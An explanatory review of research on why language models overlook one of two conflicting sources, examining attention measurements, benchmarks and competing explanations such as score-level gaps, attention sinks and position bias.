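# Uneven attention as a possible cause of language models overlooking one of two conflicting sources

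## What does it mean for a model to overlook one of two conflicting sources?

A large language model often answers a question from several texts in its input, and the texts do not always agree. Suppose a user asks how many people attended a protest, and a search tool supplies two news reports, one with a figure of 2,000 and the other with 5,000. If the model answers only "2,000 people attended", it has overlooked a source, meaning that it answered from one piece of evidence without acknowledging that the other disagrees. "Overlooked" describes only the output. The second report may have had almost no effect on the model's computation, or a large effect that did not show in the answer. One proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which these models draw information from earlier parts of their input, goes mostly to one report and too little to the other.

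The protest example is invented, but it closely resembles a real case. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) describes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had web access, giving the size of a protest outside South Korea's National Assembly on December 3, 2024 as 2,000 people. News sources in different languages gave conflicting numbers, but the answer didn't mention the conflict.

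### Four outcomes

Say that 5,000 is the correct figure. The model could then do any of the following.

| Outcome | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Reports the disagreement | "One report gives 2,000, another 5,000." |
| Chooses the right source | "5,000 people attended." |
| Chooses the wrong source | "2,000 people attended." |
| Blends the two | "About 3,500 people attended." |

Studies often conflate these outcomes because they score different things. "5,000 people attended" counts as a success in an accuracy test but as a failure in a test of the conflict detection rate (the share of conflicting inputs for which the answer says the sources disagree). An answer can also both report the conflict and choose a figure, as in "5,000, although an early report had 2,000."

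*Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) built a test from fact-checking collections on climate and health, where real passages support and refute the same claim. Eight models received a plain instruction to answer from the passages. On average, their answers conveyed between 37.8% (GPT-4o) and 67.8% (OpenAI's o3) of the conflicts that annotators had marked. An annotator also reviewed 160 answers from four of the models and found fault with half. Of the faulty answers, 42% picked one side, 17% merged the two (by averaging numbers, for example), 13% made up information that explained the contradiction away, and 5% did not answer the question.

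The merged answers are hard to explain if the model never uses the second source, because it cannot average 2,000 and 5,000 without both numbers. So uneven attention can at best explain the one-sided answers, and a study that counts all failures to report a conflict together will include cases that the explanation does not fit.

A one-sided answer is sometimes correct. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, argue that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. If 2,000 was the count at noon and 5,000 the count that evening, the model should give the newer figure and may mention the older one. If one report is plainly false, the model should disregard it. If the police and the organisers have never agreed, the model should set out both positions neutrally. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 queries with real search results and checked whether answers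 followed this scheme. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, followed it on about 74% of the queries where one source was outdated or wrong, but on only 36.2% of those where opinions or research results conflicted. The second figure rose to 87.9% when the prompt named the type of conflict, so the model was able to write two-sided answers but usually did not do so unprompted.

Common measures of factual accuracy miss the problem altogether. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, point out that such measures treat all the retrieved documents as one body of evidence and count a claim as supported if any document backs it. "2,000 people attended" therefore gets full marks. Their alternative checks each claim against each document separately and computes

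$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|},$$

where $D^+$ is the set of documents that support the claim and $D^-$ the set that contradict it. The protest answer has one of each and scores 0.5, where lower is better. An answer that gives both figures scores 0, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found the same gap from another direction. When they asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to summarise opposing perspectives, the evidence supported 92.5% of its claims, yet some sources still contributed much more to the summary than others. An answer can be entirely grounded and quite lopsided.

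### Conflict inside the input

The protest case is an in-context conflict, meaning that both of the contradictory figures are in the model's input. A model can also meet a report that contradicts what it learned in training. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field, call the protest kind inter-context conflict and the training kind context-memory conflict. (They add a third, intra-memory conflict, in which a model's trained knowledge yields different answers to the same question phrased differently.)

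Facts learned in training are stored in the model's weights and are not part of the input. Attention is divided only among parts of the input, so we can compare how much of it a model gives to each of two reports, but not how much it gives to a report and to its own training. To keep trained knowledge from determining the results, Wu and colleagues wrote some of their test passages about fictitious events, which no model could have learned about beforehand.

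The word "memory" causes some confusion with agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, because an agent's stored notes about a user are also called its memory. The system inserts these notes into the prompt like any other text, so *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) classes a clash between them and an agent's written procedures as a form of inter-context conflict.

### Search assistants and agents

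Systems that read many documents often encounter in-context conflicts. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that systems retrieve contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. In September 2025, they asked the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It retrieved documents with differing views, some of which covered exceptions such as severe allergies, but recommended vaccination for everyone without mentioning any exception. A person who reads only the answer has no reason to check. Agents can also act on such mistakes. Wu and colleagues show GPT-4o directing a user to buy an item labelled a Hawaiian shirt, although the product photo showed an ordinary T-shirt.

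But not every such failure is a failure of reading. *DRNOISE* (2026) is a set of 100 research tasks in which an agent has to work out each answer from scattered records such as ledgers and delivery logs. Two separate chains of records lead to the correct answer, and no single record states it. The experimenters then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that had done well without it; GPT-5.4 went from 81.7% to 15.7%. In all 100 of the GPT-5.4 runs they examined with the false document present, the agent retrieved both that document and at least one truthful record. It also searched less, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and found a complete chain of records in only 16 tasks, down from 45.

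When the experimenters skipped the search step and gave GPT-5.4 all the records together with the false document, it got 91 of the 100 right. This leaves much less for attention to explain than the headline drop suggests, at least for this model and these tasks. When an agent stops searching too early, the failure isn't caused by how it attends to the text it has. Still, some failures do happen at the reading stage. In two of three runs that the experimenters audited closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it. The attention hypothesis applies to cases like those two, where both sides of the conflict are already in the input. The benchmark scores whether answers are right or wrong, not whether the agent mentioned the disagreement.

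### How attention works

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Models that accept images turn them into a series of vectors too, alongside those of the text. The model then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers.

The model keeps a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's own vector, and each layer adds its output to it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector at the last position to predict the next token. In the protest example, this is where the answer becomes a "2" or a "5".

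Most of the computation in a layer happens within a single position. Attention is the part that carries information between positions. Each attention layer contains multiple heads that work in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that a head reads from the residual streams at positions up to the current one, selects which to attend to, and writes the information it gathers into the current residual stream.

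To do this the head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position. The key works like an index entry, in the comparison that *Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses: it advertises what kind of information the position holds. The value encodes the information itself. The query belongs to the position that is doing the reading, and expresses what that position is looking for. The head compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $j$ by taking their dot product, which gives a score $s_{t,j}$. (Models usually rescale the scores by a constant.) A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

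$$w_{t,j}=\frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{s_{t,i}}}.$$

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one head at one position sum to 1. So when one report gains weight, the rest of the input loses the same amount. The exponential also magnifies differences in score, so a token that scores 2 higher than another gets about 7.4 times its weight.

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights and multiplies the result by a learned matrix $W_O$, which puts it in a form that the head can add to the residual stream. Wu and colleagues regroup this sum by source. If $C_k$ is the set of tokens in source $k$, then the head's output is

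$$a_t=\sum_k u_k,\qquad u_k=\sum_{j\in C_k}w_{t,j}\,W_O v_j,$$

and $u_k$ is what source $k$ contributes through that head.

Suppose that, at the last position before the answer, a head's attention weights on the first report add up to 0.60 and those on the second to 0.05, with the rest going to the question and other text. Attention is then split very unevenly, but the first report does not necessarily contribute twelve times as much as the second. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate matrices determine which tokens a head attends to and what information it takes from them. A weight of 0.05 that falls entirely on the token "5,000" might contribute more than a weight of 0.60 spread over place names and commas, so researchers measure the length of $u_k$ as well as the weights.

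Information can also travel in several hops. If the question comes after both reports, its tokens can collect the two figures in one layer, and the last position can pick up both from those tokens in a later layer. The second report would then have influenced the answer even though the position that produced the answer hardly attended to that report directly.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

Wu and colleagues put forward the attention hypothesis to explain why models miss conflicts between sources in two languages, or between a text and an image, where they found detection rates as low as 3%. It is really a chain of three claims:

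1. Attention goes mostly to one source.
2. As a result, little of the other source reaches the computation that produces the answer.
3. With so little of it there, the model does not register the disagreement, and it answers from the dominant source.

The first claim is the easiest to check, because anyone with access to a model's internals can read off the attention weights. The second can be false even when the first is true, because a small weight can carry the one token that matters, and the model can also get the figure by an indirect route. The third is the least obvious, because noticing a contradiction requires comparing two figures, and the arithmetic of attention doesn't determine how faint the second has to be before that comparison fails.

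There are three main alternatives to uneven attention as an explanation. The model may misread the second source, for instance by taking the 5,000 to refer to a different protest, however closely it attends to that source. It may take in both figures but favor one in later processing. Or the model may detect the contradiction internally and still leave it out of the answer.

These explanations can all be true of different models, or of the same model on different questions, and much of the evidence fits every one of them. Nachshoni and colleagues, for example, found that an explicit instruction to look for conflicts raised the share of conflicts that models conveyed by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. The instruction may have drawn more attention to the neglected passage, but it could equally have prompted a closer reading, stopped one figure from crowding out the other, or led the model to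 mention a disagreement it had already detected.

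## How is the attention given to each source measured?

To test whether attention goes mostly to one source, researchers run a model on a conflicting input and save its attention weights. Outsiders can do this with an open model such as Llama-3 but not with GPT-4o, which gave the one-sided protest figure. The weights are difficult to summarize because there are so many of them. Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, has 1,024 heads, and each assigns a weight to every earlier token from every position in the input. Researchers have to reduce these weights to one or two numbers per source. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can give different results for which source got more attention.

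### Mass, ratio and share

Most studies start from the attention mass, the sum of a head's weights on all the tokens of one source. For a head at position $t$, with $C_k$ again standing for the set of tokens in source $k$,

$$m_k=\sum_{j\in C_k}w_{t,j}.$$

In the earlier example, one head gave the first protest report a mass of 0.60 and the second 0.05. We can compare the two by their ratio, $m_1/m_2=12$, or by the normalised share, $m_1/(m_1+m_2)\approx 0.92$. The share is easier to average because it stays between 0 and 1, while the ratio becomes very large whenever the second mass is close to zero. Neither measure shows the total attention given to the two reports. Masses of 0.006 and 0.0005 would give the same ratio and share, even though more than 99% of that head's attention would be elsewhere.

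Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, use a ratio. Their test gives a model a long history of chats with a user, in which a later chat makes an earlier one out of date without saying so. The user first mentions cycling to work, say, and months later mentions a broken leg. For each layer, they compute the average mass that the tokens of the final question $Q$ give to a chat $Y$:

$$s(Q\to Y)=\frac{1}{|H|\,|Q|}\sum_{h\in H}\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in Y}w^{(h)}_{i,j},$$

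where $H$ is the set of heads in the layer. They then divide the figure for the newer chat by the figure for the older one, so anything above 1 means that the question attends more to the newer chat.

When such ratios are averaged over many questions, which chat seems to get more attention can depend on which one is in the numerator. If the ratio of newer to older is 2 for one question and 0.5 for another, the mean is 1.25, which suggests that the newer chat gets more. With the older chat in the numerator, the ratios become 0.5 and 2, and the same mean now suggests that the older chat gets more. Chao and colleagues give both the mean of the individual ratios and the ratio of the average masses. The ratio of the averages doesn't have this problem, but the questions with the largest masses dominate it.

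Some studies measure the attention given to only one of the conflicting sources. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hides a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text, and in one condition surrounds it with statements in the same format, some of which give the river a different code. Liu records the attention mass on the true statement but not on its rivals. If that mass falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the missing 0.4 may have gone to a rival or to text that has nothing to do with the river, so we can't tell how the model divided its attention between the two sources.

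### Sources of different lengths

Suppose the first report has 300 tokens and gets an attention mass of 0.30, while the second has 100 tokens and gets 0.20. The first report gets more mass in total, but only 0.001 per token, compared with 0.002 for the second.

This matters most for images, which usually take up far more tokens than the text beside them. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compare the two token by token. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who put forward the attention hypothesis.) Their Modality Dominance Index is

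$$\text{MDI}=\frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|},$$

where $A_T$ and $A_O$ are the masses on the text and on the other material, and $|T|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of tokens in each. They also divide the text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens, and call the result the Attention Efficiency Index:

$$\text{AEI}=\frac{A_T/(A_T+A_O)}{|T|/(|T|+|O|)}.$$

If every token got the same weight, both indices would equal 1.

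In real models too, which source gets more attention can depend on the measure. Wu, Tang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images, a set of exam questions with pictures. In the last two layers, the image received 54.4% of the attention mass on the input and the text 45.6%. But the image had 3,584 tokens, while the text had about 119 on average. Per token, the text received 33 times as much attention as the image, and the text's AEI was about 14.

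Even the figure of 33 depends on the order of calculation. Wu, Tang and colleagues calculated the attention per token for each question and then averaged the results, so questions with very short texts can raise the figure. Dividing the average masses by the average token counts gives about 25.

Mass is the better guide to how much of a source could reach the answer, since a head adds up the contributions from all the source's tokens. Attention per token is closer to a measure of preference, but it also depends on length. Wu, Tang and colleagues also tested GraphGPT-7B, a model that answers questions about networks, and repeated the tokens that encoded the network ten times. The MDI in the last two layers rose from 0.20 to 1.35, so the source with more attention per token changed from the network to the text, although the input contained no new information.

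Most of a source's tokens are irrelevant to the answer. In the protest example, the model needs the "5,000", which may be one token in a report of a hundred. A study can count only the tokens that state the answer, as Liu does by adding up the weights on the evidence statement alone. But this can miss indirect use of the number, since a head may pick it up from a later word such as "people" without attending to the figure itself.

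### The contribution norm

A source that gets little attention can still contribute a lot if the vectors it supplies are long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) built a method on this observation in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, when many researchers treated the weights themselves as a measure of importance. In the notation used so far, their norm-based analysis replaces the weight $w_{t,j}$ with the length of the weighted vector, $\|w_{t,j}W_Ov_j\|$.

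"Attention is Not Only a Weight" tested the norm-based measure on BERT, an early language model from Google, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's attention heads gave very large weights to the separator, a marker between two paragraphs, yet changing those weights made no difference to the model's predictions. Measured by norm, the separator contributed little. The larger the weight on it, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled. BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors rather than by giving them less weight.

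Kobayashi and colleagues checked the method against word pairs marked by human annotators. They trained models to translate German into English, then guessed which German word each English word came from by taking the one with the largest weight or the one with the largest norm. In the best layer, the error rate was 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with norms. When they matched each position's attention to the English word going into the model, rather than the one coming out, the rates were 29.8% and 25.0%. Norms did better both times, although the second gap is not much larger than the variation between training runs, and they are still far from a perfect record of what the model uses.

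Wu and colleagues add up these weighted vectors over all the tokens in source $k$ to get a vector $u_k$. The length of this vector, $\|u_k\|$, is the source's contribution norm.

Suppose a head gives the first report a mass of 0.30 and the second 0.10. Suppose also that the projected value vectors $W_Ov_j$ all have length 0.2 in the first report and 0.9 in the second, and that within each report they point the same way. The contributions are then

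$$0.30\times 0.2=0.06\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10\times 0.9=0.09.$$

The first report has three times the mass and contributes less.

This calculation assumes that the vectors point the same way. If half of the second report's mass fell on vectors pointing the opposite way, the two halves would cancel and the report would contribute nothing. Vectors from different heads can also cancel, and methods handle this differently. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors from all the heads in a layer and then take the length of the sum, while Wu and colleagues take the length in each head and average the results. Two heads that write opposite vectors therefore add nothing to the first measure but add substantially to the second.

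A vector's length also leaves out its direction. A long vector might carry the number 5,000, or it might only mark the passage as being in Chinese. Wu and colleagues call their average norm a proxy for what a source contributes to the parts of the residual stream that bear on the answer. Because it is only a proxy, they do not claim that equal norms would give the best conflict detection rate. In their test with an English and a Chinese passage, the Chinese one generally contributed less, but it contributed more in layers 11 to 14. They argue that these layers don't matter for answering the question. They may well be right, but this is an interpretation, and showing which layers the answer depends on would take a separate experiment.

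### Attention sinks

Because a head's weights must sum to 1, it always has to attend to something. When no token is useful to it, the head tends to put its weight on an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but carries little content. The first token of the input is often a sink, as the separator token was in BERT.

Sinks can take up most of the attention in a model. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded the attention of every head in Mistral-7B as the model processed passages from novels. About 60% of all attention went to sinks, and in layer 2 the share was 84%. Half of the remainder went to the current token and the 64 before it. So if a study finds that two reports received attention masses of 0.06 and 0.02, those small numbers may still be much of the attention that was available.

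These percentages depend on what counts as a sink. Oskin includes the start token, the first 64 positions, every newline, and any token that takes more than 5% of a passage's attention. This definition makes sense for a novel but would be a poor choice for two short news reports. The first 64 positions could include the opening of the first report, which would then be left out of the count, while the opening of the second report would still be included. A figure in either report could also be left out because the model attended to it heavily.

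If the sink lies outside both sources, it cancels out of the ratio and the share for a single head, but it can still distort an average over heads. Suppose one head gives the two reports 0.004 and 0.001 of its attention, with nearly everything else on the sink, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.60. The first report's share is 0.8 in one head and 0.2 in the other, which averages to an even 0.5, although the first head puts almost no attention on either report. Averaging the masses before computing the share gives the first report about 0.20.

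A sink inside one of the sources is a bigger problem for measurement. *See What You Are Told* (2025) shows that some image tokens receive high attention weights although they are unrelated to the words that attend to them. Their internal vectors have unusually large values in the same dimensions as the start token's, which suggests that they are sinks. *VisiPruner* (2025) adds that such tokens have much shorter value vectors. In one example, removing the image's sink tokens freed 5.3% of the attention, and the sinks in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input) gained 5.1%, so almost none of the freed attention went to tokens with content. An image can therefore seem to receive a fair amount of attention through tokens that contribute almost nothing.

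The opposite error can also occur. In Wu, Tang and colleagues' figures, text and image together account for all the attention on the input, so any sink at the start of the prompt counts as text. Such sinks may account for part of the text's 33-fold lead. The contribution norm reduces both errors without requiring a list of sinks, because a sink's short value vector makes its contribution small.

### The position that does the reading

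A study also has to choose its reading positions. Liu uses the obvious one, the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer.

The model may do part of the retrieval before it starts to answer, however. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a document of about 32,000 tokens, along with three similar entries, and asked Mistral-7B for the code by its key word. Oskin also blocked attention to the right passage up to a chosen point in the input. When the passage became visible one position before the key word in the question, the model gave the right code in 75 of 81 cases. When it became visible one position after the key word, the model got none right. The last token of the prompt could attend to the passage in both conditions, so that access alone was not enough. The model also still needed the passage when it wrote the code. In a smaller test, removing the passage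 just before the model wrote the digits brought the score to 0 out of 8. At least for long documents with similar entries, measuring attention only at the key word or only when the model writes the answer misses something the answer depends on.

Chao and colleagues average the attention from all the question's tokens. This average includes the key word, but also words like "how" and "the", which may not attend much to either source.

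Wu, Tang and colleagues instead average over the tokens of the answer, about 208 per question for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This covers the whole response, but it mixes attention from before the model chooses a source with attention from after. Once a model has written "2,000 people", its next tokens may attend to the first report because it has already chosen that figure. The positions up to the figure are the informative ones when asking whether attention caused the choice. If the model reasons at length before it answers, these positions can include hundreds of generated tokens.

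### Which heads and layers to count

Suppose one head gives the two reports attention masses of 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Both reports average 0.45, even though neither head is balanced. This might be harmless if both heads feed into the answer, but if only the first does, the second report gets little of the attention that affects the answer. Averaging the size of the gap in each head, which is 0.7 here, would at least show that the heads attend unevenly.

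Averaging attention over all heads can hide a real skew in a few important ones. Oskin picked out 16 heads in Mistral-7B that help predict the next word by copying from earlier text. When Oskin repeated the selection on different novels, 13 of the 16 came up again, all in layers 15 to 22. Those 16 heads have less than 2% of the weight in a plain average over the model's 1,024 heads.

Wu and colleagues nonetheless average over all heads and layers. This way they don't have to decide which heads matter, and nobody can accuse them of picking the ones that fit the hypothesis. But either of these problems could go unnoticed in the overall average, so they also break the results down by layer and head.

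Liu instead measures only eight heads for each setup, the ones that attend most to the evidence in a short text where nothing competes with it. Liu then measures the same eight in longer texts. Because these heads are known to attend to the evidence when it is easy to find, a drop in their attention is informative. But if we used this method to measure how attention is split between two conflicting reports, and chose heads by their response to the first report alone, we would leave out any that specialise in the second and so create some of the skew ourselves. Choosing heads on each report separately and pooling them would avoid that.

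Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, study models that answer from an image and a retrieved document. At the last token of the prompt, they compute for every layer

$$\text{image share}=\frac{m_{\text{image}}}{m_{\text{image}}+m_{\text{text after the image}}}.$$

They leave out the tokens before the image because these often act as attention sinks. They also report the image share at each layer, which is useful because in two of their four models, the change in image share when the document contradicted the image was about three times as large in the last third of the layers as in the average over all layers.

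A share of 0.5 on their measure doesn't mean that the image and the document got equal attention, because the text after the image includes the question and the instructions as well as the document. The measure also counts attention to any sinks inside the image.

The table sets out the choices in all five studies.

| Study | What it measures | Read from | Heads and layers | Sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
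| Wu and colleagues | Contribution norm of each source | Position not specified | All, averaged | Left in, but short vectors count for little |
| Liu | Mass on the evidence | Last token of the prompt | Eight selected heads | Left in |
| Basavaraj and Chandel | Image share | Last token of the prompt | Each layer separately | Tokens before the image left out |
| Chao and colleagues | Ratio of two masses | Question tokens | Heads averaged, each layer separately | Left in |
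| Wu, Tang and colleagues | Mass, and mass per token | Answer tokens | Heads averaged, in the first, middle and last two layers | Left in |

No two rows match, so we can't compare their numbers directly. A "skew" in one study might not count as one in another.

### Separating content from position

A model may attend to a passage because of its content or its position. Chao and colleagues separate the two with a baseline. Each of their inputs contains 50 chats, about 150,000 tokens in total, and most of the chats are unrelated to the question. For each of the two relevant chats, they repeat the measurement on the chat right next to it. The neighbor is almost the same distance from the question, so position should affect both about equally, and any extra attention to the relevant chat probably reflects its content. If the second protest report got a mass of 0.05 and an unrelated text beside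 it got 0.04, we would conclude that most of the 0.05 had little to do with the protest.

The comparison with the neighbor works best when the two texts are similar in length, because a longer text receives more total attention. If a session receives more attention than its neighbor, we can conclude only that the session is relevant, not whether the model is responding to the contradiction or just to a shared topic.

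Basavaraj and Chandel come closer to measuring the effect of the contradiction itself. They give the model the same image and question twice, and change only whether the accompanying document states the correct answer or a false one. Length and position hardly change, which lets them attribute a change in the image's share of attention to the false statement. The question and instructions are the same both times, which also avoids the problem with their denominator. For two text reports, a researcher could do the same by changing the 5,000 to 2,000 so that the reports agree, and could then swap their order to see how much of the attention split depends on position.

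### What a study needs to report

Someone who wants to reproduce an attention split needs the exact model and prompt, including the order of the sources and where each begins and ends. They need to know from which positions the study measured attention, which heads and layers it counted and how it chose them, how it handled attention sinks, and whether it averaged before or after taking ratios. They also need the length of each source and the raw attention masses, since they can't recover the masses from a ratio. Liu also released the measurements for all 126,473 trials, so that others can try a different summary.

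A description that someone could check might be: "At the last token of the prompt, averaged over all heads in layers 16 to 24, the first report (140 tokens) received an attention mass of 0.09 and the second (150 tokens) received 0.03. We did not exclude the start token, which received 0.62. When we replaced the second report with an unrelated one of 150 tokens, the unrelated report received 0.02." Writing only "The first report received 75% of the attention" would leave out almost all of this information.

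## Why would one source get more attention than the other?

Because a head has a fixed amount of attention to divide, a report can lose some of it just because something else in the input scores higher. Suppose the "5,000" in the second protest report scores 6 at some head, and 1,000 neutral tokens around it score −2. The softmax gives the figure

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+1000\,e^{-2}}\approx\frac{403}{403+135}\approx 0.75$$

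of the weight. Now let the "2,000" in the first report score 6 as well. The denominator gains another 403, and the share of "5,000" drops to about 0.43.

That one rival takes as much attention weight as about 3,000 extra neutral tokens would. Liu's retrieval tests are consistent with this, since most of the models did much worse when given a single rival code for the same river but almost no worse when given unrelated filler.

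But competition alone doesn't make the split uneven. In the example, both figures end up with a weight of 0.43. The ratio between the weights of two tokens is $e^{s_1-s_2}$, so unrelated text that doesn't change their scores shrinks both weights by the same factor. For one report to get more attention than the other, its tokens must score higher or it must have more tokens.

### Scores on unmatched scales

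Wu and colleagues propose that scores for different languages, or for text and images, sit at different levels, and that ordinary training never brings them into line. The argument rests on a property of the softmax. If we add the same constant $c$ to every score, nothing changes:

$$\frac{e^{s_j+c}}{\sum_i e^{s_i+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_j}}{e^{c}\sum_i e^{s_i}}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

Suppose a head scores English tokens at around 4 and Chinese tokens at around 2. On an all-Chinese input, the weights are exactly what they would be if the scores were around 4. Training corrects a model only through its outputs, and here the outputs don't depend on the level, so training on each language alone never closes the gap. When an English passage and a Chinese passage with equally many tokens meet in one input, the English one gets

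$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^2}\approx 0.88$$

of the weight and the Chinese one 0.12.

The constant could come from the keys. If every image key differs from a comparable text key by the same vector $\delta$, then a query $q$ scores every image token higher or lower than the comparable text token by the same amount, $q\cdot\delta$. In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the keys of image and text tokens in three open models. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, image and text keys in the first layer were 0.57 to 0.95 apart, while two samples of the same type were at most 0.09 apart. They suggest that queries match text keys better because they were shaped mostly by training on text. But a difference between keys doesn't always change the scores. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to the query, then $q\cdot\delta=0$ and the two types score the same.

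Wu and colleagues present the score gap as their "mental model" of the imbalance and illustrate it with a diagram rather than measured scores. Instead, they measured the contribution norm, which would also be smaller for Chinese if Chinese tokens had shorter value vectors.

The cancellation is also exact only when every score in the input shifts by the same amount. Real inputs include a start token, and the inputs in these tests also included an English question. For example, if a 100-token passage sits beside a start token that scores 6, the passage gets 0.93 of the weight when its tokens each score 4, but only 0.65 when they each score 2. Some of the gap could therefore show up during training on Chinese alone, but whether training would correct it has to be tested.

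If this account is right, the scores a head gives to each language alone, for the same question, should predict how it divides its attention when both languages appear together. It would count against the account if those scores were already level, if the gap varied with the passages' content rather than their language, or if training on the languages separately evened out the attention. Wu and colleagues tried this last test and saw little change, whereas training on examples that combined both languages reduced the imbalance. Both results fit the account, but combined examples might also teach a model to use all of its input for a reason unrelated to this account.

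For images, a competing explanation is that attention sinks may account for some of the gap between text and image attention, as with the 33-fold lead in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even if the image scores as high as the words of the question. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) reports that text received over 90% of the attention in a vision-language model, most of it on special tokens with no useful content. The pattern looked similar when the experimenters replaced the image with noise or left it out.

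### Wording that matches the question

An attention head that looks for the answer to "How many people attended?" may give a higher score to "5,000 people attended" than to "the crowd numbered 2,000". The first phrase repeats "people attended" from the question, so its keys may fit the query better.

The evidence for this is indirect. Liu found that statements with the same format but about something other than the river barely affected accuracy, so sharing a sentence pattern isn't enough for a statement to interfere strongly. It also has to concern what the question asks about. Liu also cites an earlier benchmark, NoLiMa, in which accuracy fell faster as the text got longer when the question and the evidence had no words in common. Neither result shows how attention divides between two relevant sources with different wording. An experimenter could test this by swapping the wording of the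 two protest reports, keeping the figures and the order the same, and checking whether attention follows the wording.

Wording also complicates the bilingual tests, because Wu and colleagues always asked the question in English. They note that models detected conflicts between two Chinese passages about as well as between two English ones, so the models could evidently relate an English question to Chinese text. But a Chinese passage may still get less attention than an English one that shares the question's words. Asking in Chinese would help separate the explanations. If the skew reversed, the cause would be the match between question and passage rather than a fixed level of attention for each language.

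### Position in the input

When texts conflict, models often favour the one that comes first. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each passage contributed to a summary by removing the passage and measuring how much less likely the summary became, averaged over combinations of the other passages. On questions where the passages described different things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of Llama-3.1-8B's summary. Each question had about three passages, so an even share would have been about a third. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found the same tendency in summaries of several news articles.

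The effect of source order varies a great deal. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models one document for each side of a yes-or-no question. Llama-3.1-70B was only 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which pairs reliable sources with unreliable ones, found that Llama models favored earlier sources by a wide margin, while order usually made no difference to Google's Gemma models or OpenAI's o3-mini. Order can also have a large effect when sources don't conflict. In *Lost at the End* (2026), models used retrieved passages to answer questions about pictures, and moving the useful passage from first to last lowered their scores by 16 to 26 percentage points.

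The later source sometimes has the advantage. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a written summary and a conflicting series of measurements, and asked them whether a risk would be high or low. Accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came second. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger position effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and almost none in models that reasoned at length before answering.

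These results all describe models' answers, and a model can favour the first report for reasons other than attention. Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, measured the attention itself. In ten models, the question's tokens attended more to the documents at the beginning and end of a list than to those in the middle. The pattern disappeared when the experimenters removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", which suggests that it depends on visible boundaries between documents. With only two reports, one is at the beginning and the other at the end. The pattern therefore explains why a model might neglect a third report between them, but not which of the two will get more attention.

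For that we need something that treats the beginning and the end differently. One candidate is the causal mask, the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Take three tokens, and let every position spread its attention evenly over what it can reach. After one layer, the second position holds a mixture of tokens 1 and 2, and the third holds a mixture of all three. In the next layer the third position again gives each position a weight of 1/3, but now the first token is present in all three. Its share of the result is

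$$\frac13\left(1+\frac12+\frac13\right)=\frac{11}{18}\approx 0.61,$$

compared with 0.28 for the second token and 0.11 for the third.

A third team, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a simplified model with only attention layers, this process continues until the first token accounts for everything. They also suggest that the same structure produces attention sinks, because the first token is the one token that every later position can draw on, directly or through others.

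*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives a formula for the case where attention is spread evenly. If two equally long reports fill the input, the formula puts the first report's share of influence on the result at 50% after one layer, 85% after two and 97% after three. The share grows because, after the first layer, the second report's tokens already carry information from the first, so attention to the second report also brings in some of the first. The attention weights are still even, so a researcher who added up the attention on each report in any one layer would find no skew, although the first report had far more influence on the result.

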